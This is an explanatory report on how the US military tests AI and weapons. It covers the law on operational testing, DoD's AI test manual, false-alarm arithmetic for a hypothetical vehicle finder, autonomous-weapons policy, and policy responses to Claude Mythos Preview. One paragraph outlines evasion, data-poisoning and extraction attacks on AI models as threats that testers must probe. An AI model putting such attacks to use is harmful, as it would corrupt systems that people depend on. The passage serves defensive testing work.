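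Government decisions followed the demonstrations, but other causes could explain them. Horowitz notes that in 2017 China published a national AI strategy that called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to build a first-mover advantage. It came out in July, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, and a strategy for a whole economy usually takes longer to write. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to have influenced it, but China's government had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" plan in July 2015, eight months before that match. The National Interest also reports that the Chinese military's early thinking on AI drew on its close study of American defence projects, which fits the explanation that China feared falling behind a rival.

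In October 2017 President Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that the military should speed up intelligentization. The military had yet to adopt a formal plan, or even a definition of the term, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA. The paper describes theorists' predictions that *Star Wars* would "become a reality" as "not authoritative".

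The evidence linking AlphaGo to purchases is weaker still. The Chinese military has been opaque about its AI strategy, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, so outsiders can't easily tell why it signed a particular contract. AlphaGo probably changed what Chinese officers wrote about, and may have made leaders feel more urgency. If it also changed what the military bought, spending should have risen faster on software for planning and command, which resemble playing Go, than on software for steering vehicles. A researcher with budgets from before and after 2016 could check this.

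### Claude Mythos Preview and the US government

The case that a demonstration influenced government decisions is stronger for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to break in) in operating systems, web browsers and other software, according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. Anthropic argued that the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wide release, and limited access to about 40 organisations. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model for defence, mostly to look for flaws in their own systems.

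As in a showcase, the vendor had announced the results, but engineers could check each flaw, and an organisation with access could run the model on its own software. The total number of flaws is less informative because it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised.

Several parts of the government responded within weeks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies electronically and protects military networks, was using the model by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in their dispute over Claude. A Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI was reportedly testing the model too. Anthropic had also briefed CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that CISA still had no access on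 21 April.

The White House then began to change its policy. It planned to offer major agencies a version of the model, iTnews reports, citing Bloomberg. By 29 April officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and take on new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that CISA received full access in June, but that the White House's cyber office had still not set clear rules for using the model. These decisions concerned access, and are not evidence of a purchase, because an agency can test or use a model without paying for it.

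The best evidence that the demonstration mattered is that the government acted against its own declared position. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and that order would have kept them from using Mythos too. Anthropic's older models are a rough comparison. They faced the same restrictions, but the reported effort to get around the restrictions came only after Mythos appeared.

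Other factors also contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on 17 April to discuss the government's use of Mythos, which gave him a chance to lobby them. One of Axios' sources described the draft guidance as a way to "save face and bring em back in", so some officials may have wanted to end the dispute anyway and used Mythos as an excuse. Any drafts of the guidance from before 7 April would support that explanation.

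Fear also contributed to the White House's plan, which it made amid concern that Mythos could greatly increase cyber risk. But much of that fear came from the capabilities Mythos had demonstrated, so fear was one way the demonstration influenced the plan, not a separate explanation for it.

The gap between the NSA and CISA shows how much factors other than demonstrated capability affect adoption. CISA knew about the model's abilities in April but did not get full access until June. The delay might fit Horowitz's theory, because the administration had reduced CISA's capacity over the previous year. But Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed it down, and Anthropic was also choosing who could use the model.

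## What operational testing adds

An agency with access to Claude Mythos Preview could itself check each software flaw the model reported. Few military products are that easy to check. To learn whether an anti-aircraft gun or a target finder will work in a war, ordinary troops have to use it while other troops play the enemy. The officials best placed to arrange this test are the ones buying the product, and they may not want to hear that it fails. The United States therefore has a separate office approve the test plan and report on the results for its largest weapon programmes.

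### From "fly before you buy" to the law of 1983

In the 1960s the military gave troops the M16 rifle without adequate testing and it failed in combat, according to POGO, a watchdog group. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, outsiders whom the Nixon administration had asked to review the Pentagon's organisation, found that the services did too little operational testing and that nobody above them oversaw it. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, promoted a policy of "fly before you buy", under which the military tried prototypes before committing to production. The Lightweight Fighter contest was one result. But the Pentagon's senior testing official still worked for its head of research and engineering, whose main job was to develop weapons.

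Congress created the operational test office in September 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* traces the law to problems with the Army's Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. The Army did not fully work out how to test the Bradley until late in development, and the vehicle missed its requirements for weight, operating in water and the number of soldiers it could carry.

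In 1986 Congress required major programmes to complete an initial operational test before going beyond low-rate production, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. The Pentagon had cancelled the Sergeant York a year earlier, after a test of this kind.

### What the law requires

Under section 139 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an operational test has to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat. Equipment is effective, roughly, if a unit can use it to carry out its mission. It is suitable if the unit can keep using it, which depends on reliability, maintenance, safety and training.

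The president appoints a civilian as director with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may not take charge of developmental testing. The director can go to the Secretary without anyone's permission, see any Pentagon record needed for the job, and send observers to any operational test.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, restricts production. It covers major programmes to acquire large weapon systems, certain large parts of those programmes, and elements of missile defence. A simulation alone does not count as an operational test. Before the test, the director must approve the plan and its funding in writing. The manufacturer's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do in combat, and the manufacturer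 has no say in the criteria for judging performance.

Afterwards the director reports whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and Congress's defence committees must receive identical copies of the report before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production. Until then, the programme may build only the minimum needed to supply the test, set up a production line and increase output in an orderly way. If that exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary must give reasons, according to the law's text on GovInfo.

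However, the director cannot veto production. Section 4171 requires the Pentagon to wait for the test and the report, but not for a good result, so a Secretary could still order a weapon after reading that it is ineffective. The Aviationist (2026), a website on military aviation, gives a recent example. The office reported that none of the F-35 fighters delivered that year with an upgrade called Technical Refresh 3 was ready for combat, but it could not make the Pentagon refuse them.

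The law also permits the Pentagon to put a system into operation before the full-production decision, as it did with Predator. In that case, the director only has to report as soon as practicable.

The director's strongest power is over the test plan, because a major programme can't start its operational test without an approved one. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans. It turned down one test plan and one longer-term test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality.

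Otherwise the office depends on people reading its reports. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press picks up the annual report and Congress pays attention to it. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026 after the office pulled all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. POGO found that annual reports were still online but unlinked, and published its own links. Section 139 guarantees Congress an unclassified annual report but does not require the Pentagon to post it online.

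### Keeping some images from the developer

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, and leaves out generative AI. Our vehicle finder is the kind of system it covers. The manual divides the finder's images into four sets:

| Set | Who may use it | Purpose |
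|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | To teach the model, never to judge how it will perform in the field |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | To check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | To measure what the finished model can and can't do |
| Independent test | Testers only | To estimate how the model will perform in real operations, including unfamiliar ones |

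Suppose the company collects 100,000 images of desert roads, trains the model on 80,000 and splits the rest equally between validation and test. The model may do very well on the 10,000 test images simply because they come from the same flights as the training images. The independent set must not contain any image from the training, validation or test sets, and it has to represent real operations. For the Army's drones, it might include forests, snow, trucks under nets and pictures garbled by a weak video link. A "trusted agent" helps the testers build this set, and the testers keep it from the company.

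The testers do need to see the company's data, because they can't tell whether snow is new to the model without knowing what the company trained it on. The manual therefore makes the programme manager responsible for getting them the training data and technical details of the model, and has testers help write this access into contracts. The Army should agree on this access before it chooses a company, since afterwards the company can charge a high price for the same files.

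The manual allows testers to examine the model by itself but requires them to test it inside the whole system. A model that works well on a large computer in the company's office may do worse after engineers compress it to fit on a drone. When the model detects a truck, the alert also has to reach the analyst's screen before the truck leaves.

### How 95% accuracy becomes 25 false alarms per vehicle

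The manual names three measures of a model's performance. For the vehicle finder, accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly, recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A vendor can honestly advertise high accuracy even if the model's precision in the field will be very low.

Suppose the company tests the tool on 1,000 images, half of which show a vehicle, and it classifies 95% of each half correctly. The Army then uses it over the front for an eight-hour shift. The tool examines one image every three seconds, or 9,600 in all, and only 20 of them show a vehicle.

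| | Company's images | One shift at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a vehicle | 500 | 20 |
| Images without one | 500 | 9,580 |
| Vehicles found | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 479 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 4% |
| False alarms per vehicle found | 0.05 | 25 |

The tool performs as well at the front as it did in the company's test. It still raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images, but nearly all the images are now empty, so most of its alarms are false. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate. The tool would also pass a developmental test that required it to find nine in ten vehicles with no more than one false alarm a minute, since that limit allows 480 false alarms in a 480-minute shift.

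The company could set the tool to flag fewer images. Suppose it then raises false alarms on only 0.5% of the empty images but finds 16 of the 20 vehicles. The analysts would get 48 false alarms, or three for each vehicle found, and the tool would miss four vehicles instead of one. A unit looking for trucks to strike might prefer this setting, but a unit guarding a headquarters might not.

A test set with as few vehicles as the front would measure recall poorly. With 9,600 images and 20 vehicles, testers would get a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, but finding 19 of the 20 vehicles is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. They can instead measure recall on several hundred vehicles and the false-alarm rate on thousands of empty images, then calculate precision for the share of images they expect to contain vehicles in the field.

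### Analysts, attackers and later changes

An analyst should look at each alarm before anyone acts on it, so the operational test has to measure the analyst and the tool together. Suppose analysts confirm 90% of the real vehicles and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. After one shift they would report 17 real vehicles and 24 that don't exist. At 20 seconds per alarm, checking them all would also take almost three hours.

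The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to examine response times and how much work the system can handle. Testers must also find out whether users can predict the system's behavior, and whether users notice and react when it does something unexpected. For the vehicle finder, testers could have a second group of analysts search the same video without the tool. If that group reports more real vehicles and fewer that aren't there, the tool is making the unit worse at finding vehicles.

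The manual also requires attacks on the AI itself. In an evasion attack, the enemy changes what the camera records, for example by painting a truck in a pattern that the model classifies as a bush. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the images used to train or check the model. If a saboteur labels every truck with a white roof as "no vehicle", the tool may fail to detect such trucks, and an ordinary test won't reveal this unless it includes a white-roofed truck. Other attacks involve querying a system to learn about it or extracting information from it.

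Testing continues after the system enters service. The programme needs a plan for monitoring the system, with criteria for when to test it again. The testers must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system starts to perform badly. They must also make it possible to detect "data drift" in time. Drift happens when incoming images no longer resemble those the model learned from, which a new camera or the first snow could cause.

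The Army could check for drift by having analysts each month search random pieces of video without the tool until they find 60 vehicles. It could then order a new test if the tool had missed nine or more of them. A tool that still found 95% of vehicles would trigger an unnecessary test less than 1% of the time, while one that had dropped to 80% would trigger a test about 87% of the time.

### What recent tests have found

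DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the operational test office, compares its recent judgements with those of the previous nine years:

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Four of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness in 2025 were partly effective. The drop from 53% to 36% may well be chance, since four or fewer of 11 systems would pass about 21% of the time if the rate were still 53%. The nine-year figures are more informative. About half the systems the office judged were not fully effective, and about half were not fully suitable, even though systems usually go through developmental tests first.

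DOT&E seldom reports the results of developers' own tests, so these figures don't show how often an earlier success misled anyone. Some cases show more clearly what a demonstration would have missed.

The Army began issuing its new squad rifles in March 2024, along with the M157, an electronic sight that measures the distance to a target and calculates where to aim. That October, soldiers used them in an operational assessment at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and could engage targets at longer distances. Visitors to a firing range would have seen these results. But on most of the automatic rifles, the sight did not stay aligned with the barrel in either this assessment or a separate airborne test. Soldiers also reported ill effects from their weapons' gases and worried about how hot the suppressors became.

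A test of a new Army air-defence launcher, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, from July to November 2024 revealed a reloading problem that a film of a launch would not have shown. Soldiers demonstrated that the launcher could defeat some of its intended targets, but they completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the crane trucks that lift the missiles leaked hydraulic fluid.

The launcher's test was also flawed. A simulation was supposed to supply many more engagements, but it failed to produce a missile flight for most of them, which left two live flights as the evidence of effectiveness. Even if both were complete successes, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be only 22%. The Army nevertheless moved the programme into its rapid fielding phase in April 2025 and sent prototypes to South Korea. DOT&E says that more live testing is necessary.

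Demonstrations sometimes leave out realistic targets. The Army and Navy are jointly developing a hypersonic missile, and in December 2024 they completed its first successful flight from the Army's launcher. But the Navy's initial flight and sled tests had not included realistic targets, so they provided no direct evidence of what the missile would destroy. DOT&E warns that commanders may therefore fire too many or too few missiles at a target.

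The Army's personnel and pay software shows how a test can lead to repairs. In a trial in 2022 and 2023, users had to rely on workarounds they could not have sustained for long. The Army changed the software and tested it again in fiscal 2025. Users no longer needed those workarounds, and testers found that the earlier security weaknesses were gone. Users still rated the software as only marginally usable, and at any one time 4,000 to 5,000 help requests affecting someone's pay were unresolved.

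### Small samples, late tests and changing software

Operational tests of expensive weapons are often too small to measure reliability well. When DOT&E approved the test strategy for the Army's Precision Strike Missile in August 2025, it said the Army should pay for more missiles so that the test would be more likely to support a full evaluation. In fiscal 2025, the office assessed the testing of 26 systems and considered it fully adequate for only 16.

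A small test can still find serious faults. If a fault affects three attempts in ten, it has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in five attempts. The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing also allows testers to add data from the manufacturer's and developmental tests if a formal review finds it suitable. Small samples are less of a problem when testing an AI model by itself, because running it on another thousand images costs very little. They remain a problem when testing the analysts, because an exercise with real troops and a live opponent is expensive even if the software is cheap.

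Critics also complain that the tests come too late, when changing the design costs the most. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news article on a GAO audit, says testing problems have contributed to delays in getting weapons to troops. GAO recommended involving testers when officials first plan a purchase, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for their views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. DOT&E also wants to merge much of manufacturer, developmental and operational testing. This should reveal faults sooner, but testers who helped shape a product may find it harder to report later that the product is bad.

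Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in May 2025, when he ordered the office's staff cut by more than half and said some of its work was redundant and slowed fielding. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office is valuable but burdensome, and that reducing its scope "might make some sense". LaPlante defended the office's independence, arguing that the people who build or manage a weapon may not admit they tested it badly.

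Another complaint is that written requirements can be years out of date when testers apply them. Predator failed to meet the Air Force's requirements while commanders were finding it useful. But section 4171 requires the director to assess whether a system is effective and suitable for combat, which is a broader question than whether it meets its requirements. Under the instruction, testers must also use the latest intelligence about threats. A 2017 law also lets the services send Congress a comparison with older equipment, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. Such a comparison would be useful for AI. A vehicle finder that helps analysts find 60% of vehicles would fail a 90% requirement, but the Army might still want it if the same analysts find only 45% without it.

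Troops may also receive a different version of the software from the one tested. The Army found the cause of a software fault in the new launch unit for its Javelin anti-tank missile and wrote two updates. In March 2026 DOT&E reported that the updates had not yet been through integrated testing with soldiers, although the Army expected to start urgent fielding in the first three months of that year. DOT&E recommended finishing the tests before the first unit received the equipment.

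For AI, the manual requires testers to record which version of the model and data they used, identify what to test again after retraining, and automate as much testing as possible. Testers could run each new version of the vehicle finder on the independent images in an afternoon. But those images become less useful if the company learns its score each time. If it submits 20 versions that all have a true recall of 90%, and the set contains 400 vehicles, the best version will probably score about 93% by luck, and the company will want to field that one. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, and testers could save some of the new images for the version the Army intends to use.

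## Which military AI systems must be tested before they are fielded

Many military AI products never have to go through an operational test like the one that ended the Sergeant York program. Whether a test is required depends on the product's cost, the pathway the Pentagon uses to buy it, whether it is a weapon, and the type of AI it contains.

Whether a system must be tested also depends on who made the rule. The Pentagon can't waive a law unless Congress wrote a waiver into it. The Pentagon's own directives, instructions and manuals bind its staff, but its leaders can rewrite them or grant exceptions. The January 2026 AI strategy created a board to waive requirements that aren't in law. Guidebooks, such as the 2025 one on developmental testing of AI, are advice that a programme manager can ignore unless a contract or a binding rule refers to them.

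The main rules in December 2026 were these:

| System | Required test | Source of the rule | Who can waive it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weapon programmes | Initial operational test before full production | Law | Nobody, though the Pentagon may still buy a system that does badly | The Secretary and Congress |
| Middle-tier programmes | Operational demonstration | Pentagon policy | Pentagon officials | The programme's decision-makers, and the operational test office if it oversees the programme |
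| Software pathway | Tests of each release, more thorough for riskier missions | Pentagon policy | Pentagon officials | The same |
| Autonomous weapons | Realistic developmental and operational tests, and usually senior reviews | Pentagon policy | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases | Senior Pentagon officials; Congress hears of waivers |
| General-purpose models for office work | Security checks, but no set test of performance yet | Pentagon policy | Pentagon officials | The officials who approve the model for the network |
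| AI bought as a service | Operational test only if the service affects what troops can do in the field | Pentagon policy | Pentagon officials | The buyer and its testers |

A product can fall under more than one row of the table. If the Army buys our vehicle finder as software for analysts, the software pathway's rules apply. If it puts the same software on a drone that attacks any truck it finds, the rules on autonomous weapons apply as well.

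### Weapon programmes and the faster pathways

Section 4171 bars the largest programmes from entering full production before an operational test, and the law contains no waiver. A companion law, section 4172, requires realistic tests of whether a system survives enemy fire and whether a munition destroys its targets. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full version of those tests early in development by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

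Both laws suit manufactured hardware, and AI mostly comes under them as part of a larger weapon, such as the software that picks out targets for a tank's gunner. By law, a middle-tier programme, whatever its cost, counts as a major programme only if the director of the operational test office designates it as one for testing purposes. So Pentagon policy, rather than law, usually requires the operational demonstration for such programmes, and officials have more freedom to decide how much testing is enough. The Army's new air-defence launcher, for example, entered rapid fielding with two live flights as the evidence that it worked.

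The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI applies to every acquisition pathway, so a manager can't avoid it by choosing a faster one. It also covers missile defence and secret programmes. The operational test office supervises testing for the systems on its oversight list and must approve any exception for them. For other systems, the Department names no outside official who must approve an exception.

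### Fewer testers and a shorter list

The oversight list has become much shorter, and the office has lost about half its civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5, then 9 |
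| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth, who had complained that the office slowed fielding, told it to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. This order and the staff cuts that came with it may not explain the whole drop in the oversight list, because GAO refers to several factors. Programmes also leave the list when they finish testing, but the fall to 173 in one year was unusual, since the list had held between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the previous four years.

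The list is now shorter, but the office has more programmes for each civilian post, nearly four in January 2026 compared with about three before the cuts. These posts include administrative staff but not military staff. Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms it needs for secret programmes.

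These officers have a reason to complain, because they lost colleagues and took on more work, but they are also the people most likely to notice when nobody is checking a test plan. GAO itself reached a similar conclusion, although it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

The officers also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported no case of this, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes. The law requires the director to oversee major programmes and allows the director to add others, but with 45 civilian posts, the director has a strong reason to add few.

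A programme that leaves the list may still be tested, because each service has its own operational test agency, but nobody outside the service has to approve the plan or report on the result. The lack of outside review may matter little for a new truck, but it matters more when a product's sponsor has already promised the head of the service that it works.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would make further cuts, reducing the office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

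### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

The strictest Pentagon policy on AI testing concerns weapons that choose their own targets. The policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, was first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

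Both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or asks for instructions if it can't. If engineers later change the software, or the weapon's behaviour changes because it has kept learning, testers must check that the change has not weakened the safety features.

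Most autonomous weapons also need two approvals from senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. At the first review, officials check that the programme has a plan for adequate tests, and at the second, that the tests have shown what the plan required. Semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous ones are exempt from these reviews. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself under a sailor's supervision is exempt because nobody could approve each shot in time.

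The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is therefore important. If our vehicle finder marks trucks on a screen and an analyst chooses which of them a drone attacks, the drone is semi-autonomous, so it needs tests but no senior review. If the tool marks 60 trucks an hour and the analyst approves all of them after a glance, the drone is still officially semi-autonomous, although the tool is in effect choosing the targets. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

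The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but a legal review is still required. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the defence act for 2026, now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. Because the notice comes after the waiver, Congress may first learn of a weapon when troops already have it.

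The directive leaves out a good deal of military AI, including cyber weapons, unarmed drones, and software that only recommends targets. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed to DefenseScoop in 2023 that it did not cover cyber weapons and said that other policies governed them.

Target recommendations may be the more serious omission, because a reliable missile will still destroy the wrong building if given the wrong coordinates. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran in 2026, reportedly caused by outdated data that labelled the school a military site. It isn't established that AI contributed to the error. But testing the weapon could not have prevented the error, and an AI tool that uses the same data could repeat it many times.

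The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules, although the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the changes.

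A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how an update would prevent friendly fire if it sped up fielding or shortened testing. He included mistakes that start with target recommendations, which the present directive does not cover. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally expels American forces. To reveal that weakness, testers would have to play an enemy who wants the weapon to fire, not just one who hides or jams.

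Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about an update because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work. Commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops, but wanting reliable weapons doesn't guarantee that the military will finish testing them before buying them. The Army officers who bought the Sergeant York wanted a reliable gun, yet they bought it before its final tests.

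### The AI that the test manual leaves out

The Department of Defense's AI testing manual, in force since 9 December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI." The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these types mature. The manual does cover supervised learning, where the testers' job is clearest because they can mark the right answers beforehand, such as whether a picture contains a truck.

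In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, repeating whatever earns it a reward. Heron's winning program in the AlphaDogfight Trials learned this way, and so did software that later flew the X-62A. Testers have no list of correct dogfighting moves to check such a program against. They can count its wins, but it may have learned a trick that works only against the opponents it practised with.

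Generative AI is hard to test for a different reason. Two good summaries of the same intelligence report can have almost no sentences in common, so someone has to read both to judge them. The manual excludes generative models, but it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations" (invented or unfaithful content), a fault best known in those models.

The exclusion was sensible in 2024, because a detailed procedure written then might have been wrong, and a bad compulsory test can be worse than none. But it leaves out the models that most of the Pentagon's staff now use. In a product such as Maven, the manual covers the algorithms that mark objects in images but not the language model that summarises the results, so a tester may have no rules for that part.

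The Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing still applies to these systems. It requires realistic tests but was not written for AI. Advice fills some of the gap. The manual refers testers to a toolkit on responsible AI for details of how to judge whether a system is, for instance, traceable and governable. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing but also leaves most of the problems of generative AI for later. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes newer guidance that took effect on 8 September, but that guidance covers software that staff build with AI's help, so it doesn't provide the missing test for the models.

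### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to fill part of this gap. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), another part of the defence act for 2026, requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the department uses or wants to buy. It covers generative models as well as simpler ones. The act became law on 18 December 2025 and sets four deadlines:

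| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team from across the department |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework, including performance standards and test procedures |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system |

The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each task. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time. The framework isn't due until June 2027, so in December 2026 no model had to pass an assessment under it.

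To count as "major", a system must be part of an important information system or affect how one works, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and support either military operations or the department's other work. GenAI.mil and Maven have far more than 500 users. Our vehicle finder might fall short if only one brigade's 40 analysts use it to find targets. The threshold probably covers the systems that affect the most staff, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a targeting tool can do.

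Section 1533 also doesn't require the Pentagon to finish an assessment before it starts using a system, to withdraw a system that does badly, or to repeat the assessment whenever the model changes. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, an assessment from July 2027 would describe a model that is two versions old by the following January. The team could solve this by setting a short expiry date for assessments, since the framework has to include time periods for validating models.

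The department's chief AI officer leads the team. That official's office took over Maven in 2026, so it will help write the standards for its own product. The law's list of other members includes the services' information chiefs and acquisition heads. The operational test office is not on the list, although the Secretary may add it.

LawAI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Another creates a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating the most advanced AI and reducing its risks.

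### Checking for neutrality

In late 2026, the Pentagon made only one check on language models more specific, and it has little to do with military performance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October on two principles from an executive order that Trump signed in 2025. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" requires it not to favour partisan views unless the user asks for them.

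Compliance with the principles is mandatory. Before buying a model, buyers must obtain enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies. The memo gives them templates for deciding what the vendor must disclose, requesting it and writing it into the contract, and they can adapt the wording to the risk.

This is a review of documents that the contractor supplies. A buyer could add its own test, but the guidance, as Harper reports it, focuses on information from vendors. According to the guidance, a contractor further from the model's developer may have less information to offer, so a company that resells another company's model may know little about how the model works.

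Testing for truthfulness would be useful. A planner needs to know how often a model makes up the number of bridges on a route, and whether its output indicates when it lacks the information. A politically neutral model can still misread a map reference.

### What the 2027 defence act might change

The defence act for 2027 was still a bill in early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and Democrats cited the military action involving Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare the House's bill only with a Senate committee draft. In December, the House Armed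 Services Committee's web page *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed no agreed final text.

The two versions take rather different approaches. According to MeriTalk, the House committee's bill would create a "rapid deployment framework" so that the Pentagon can more quickly add AI models to its shared platforms, approve their security, deploy them and govern them. The bill would also set up a programme to report and analyse failures of AI systems across the department. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons but leave most of the details to the department.

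The Senate committee would write into law the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires and add testing criteria. Liang reports that the operational test office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Systems would have to record how they select targets and let operators intervene. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

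If the reviews were required by law, the Pentagon could no longer remove them by revising its own directive. But the committee would be giving the test office more work in a year when the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress also restores the money, the office might meet the new duty mostly by reading other people's test reports.

A record of failures could be useful even if Congress drops everything else, because an operational test may include a few hundred attempts, whereas thousands of people use a fielded system every day. The record would still omit failures that nobody notices.

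### Civil agencies, Britain and NATO

American civil agencies have a clearer duty to test some AI before they use it. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing but must report the waiver to the budget office. Small pilots can also be exempt, so an agency may use a product on real cases before meeting all the requirements.

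A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. It encourages agencies to test products before choosing one and to include continued testing and monitoring in the contract.

Neither memorandum applies to national security systems. The exemption depends on what a system does, and the legal definition of a national security system excludes those used for routine business such as payroll, which the Pentagon also runs. M-25-21 could therefore require a test for an AI tool that decides whether a soldier has been overpaid, but it would not require one for a tool that suggests bombing targets.

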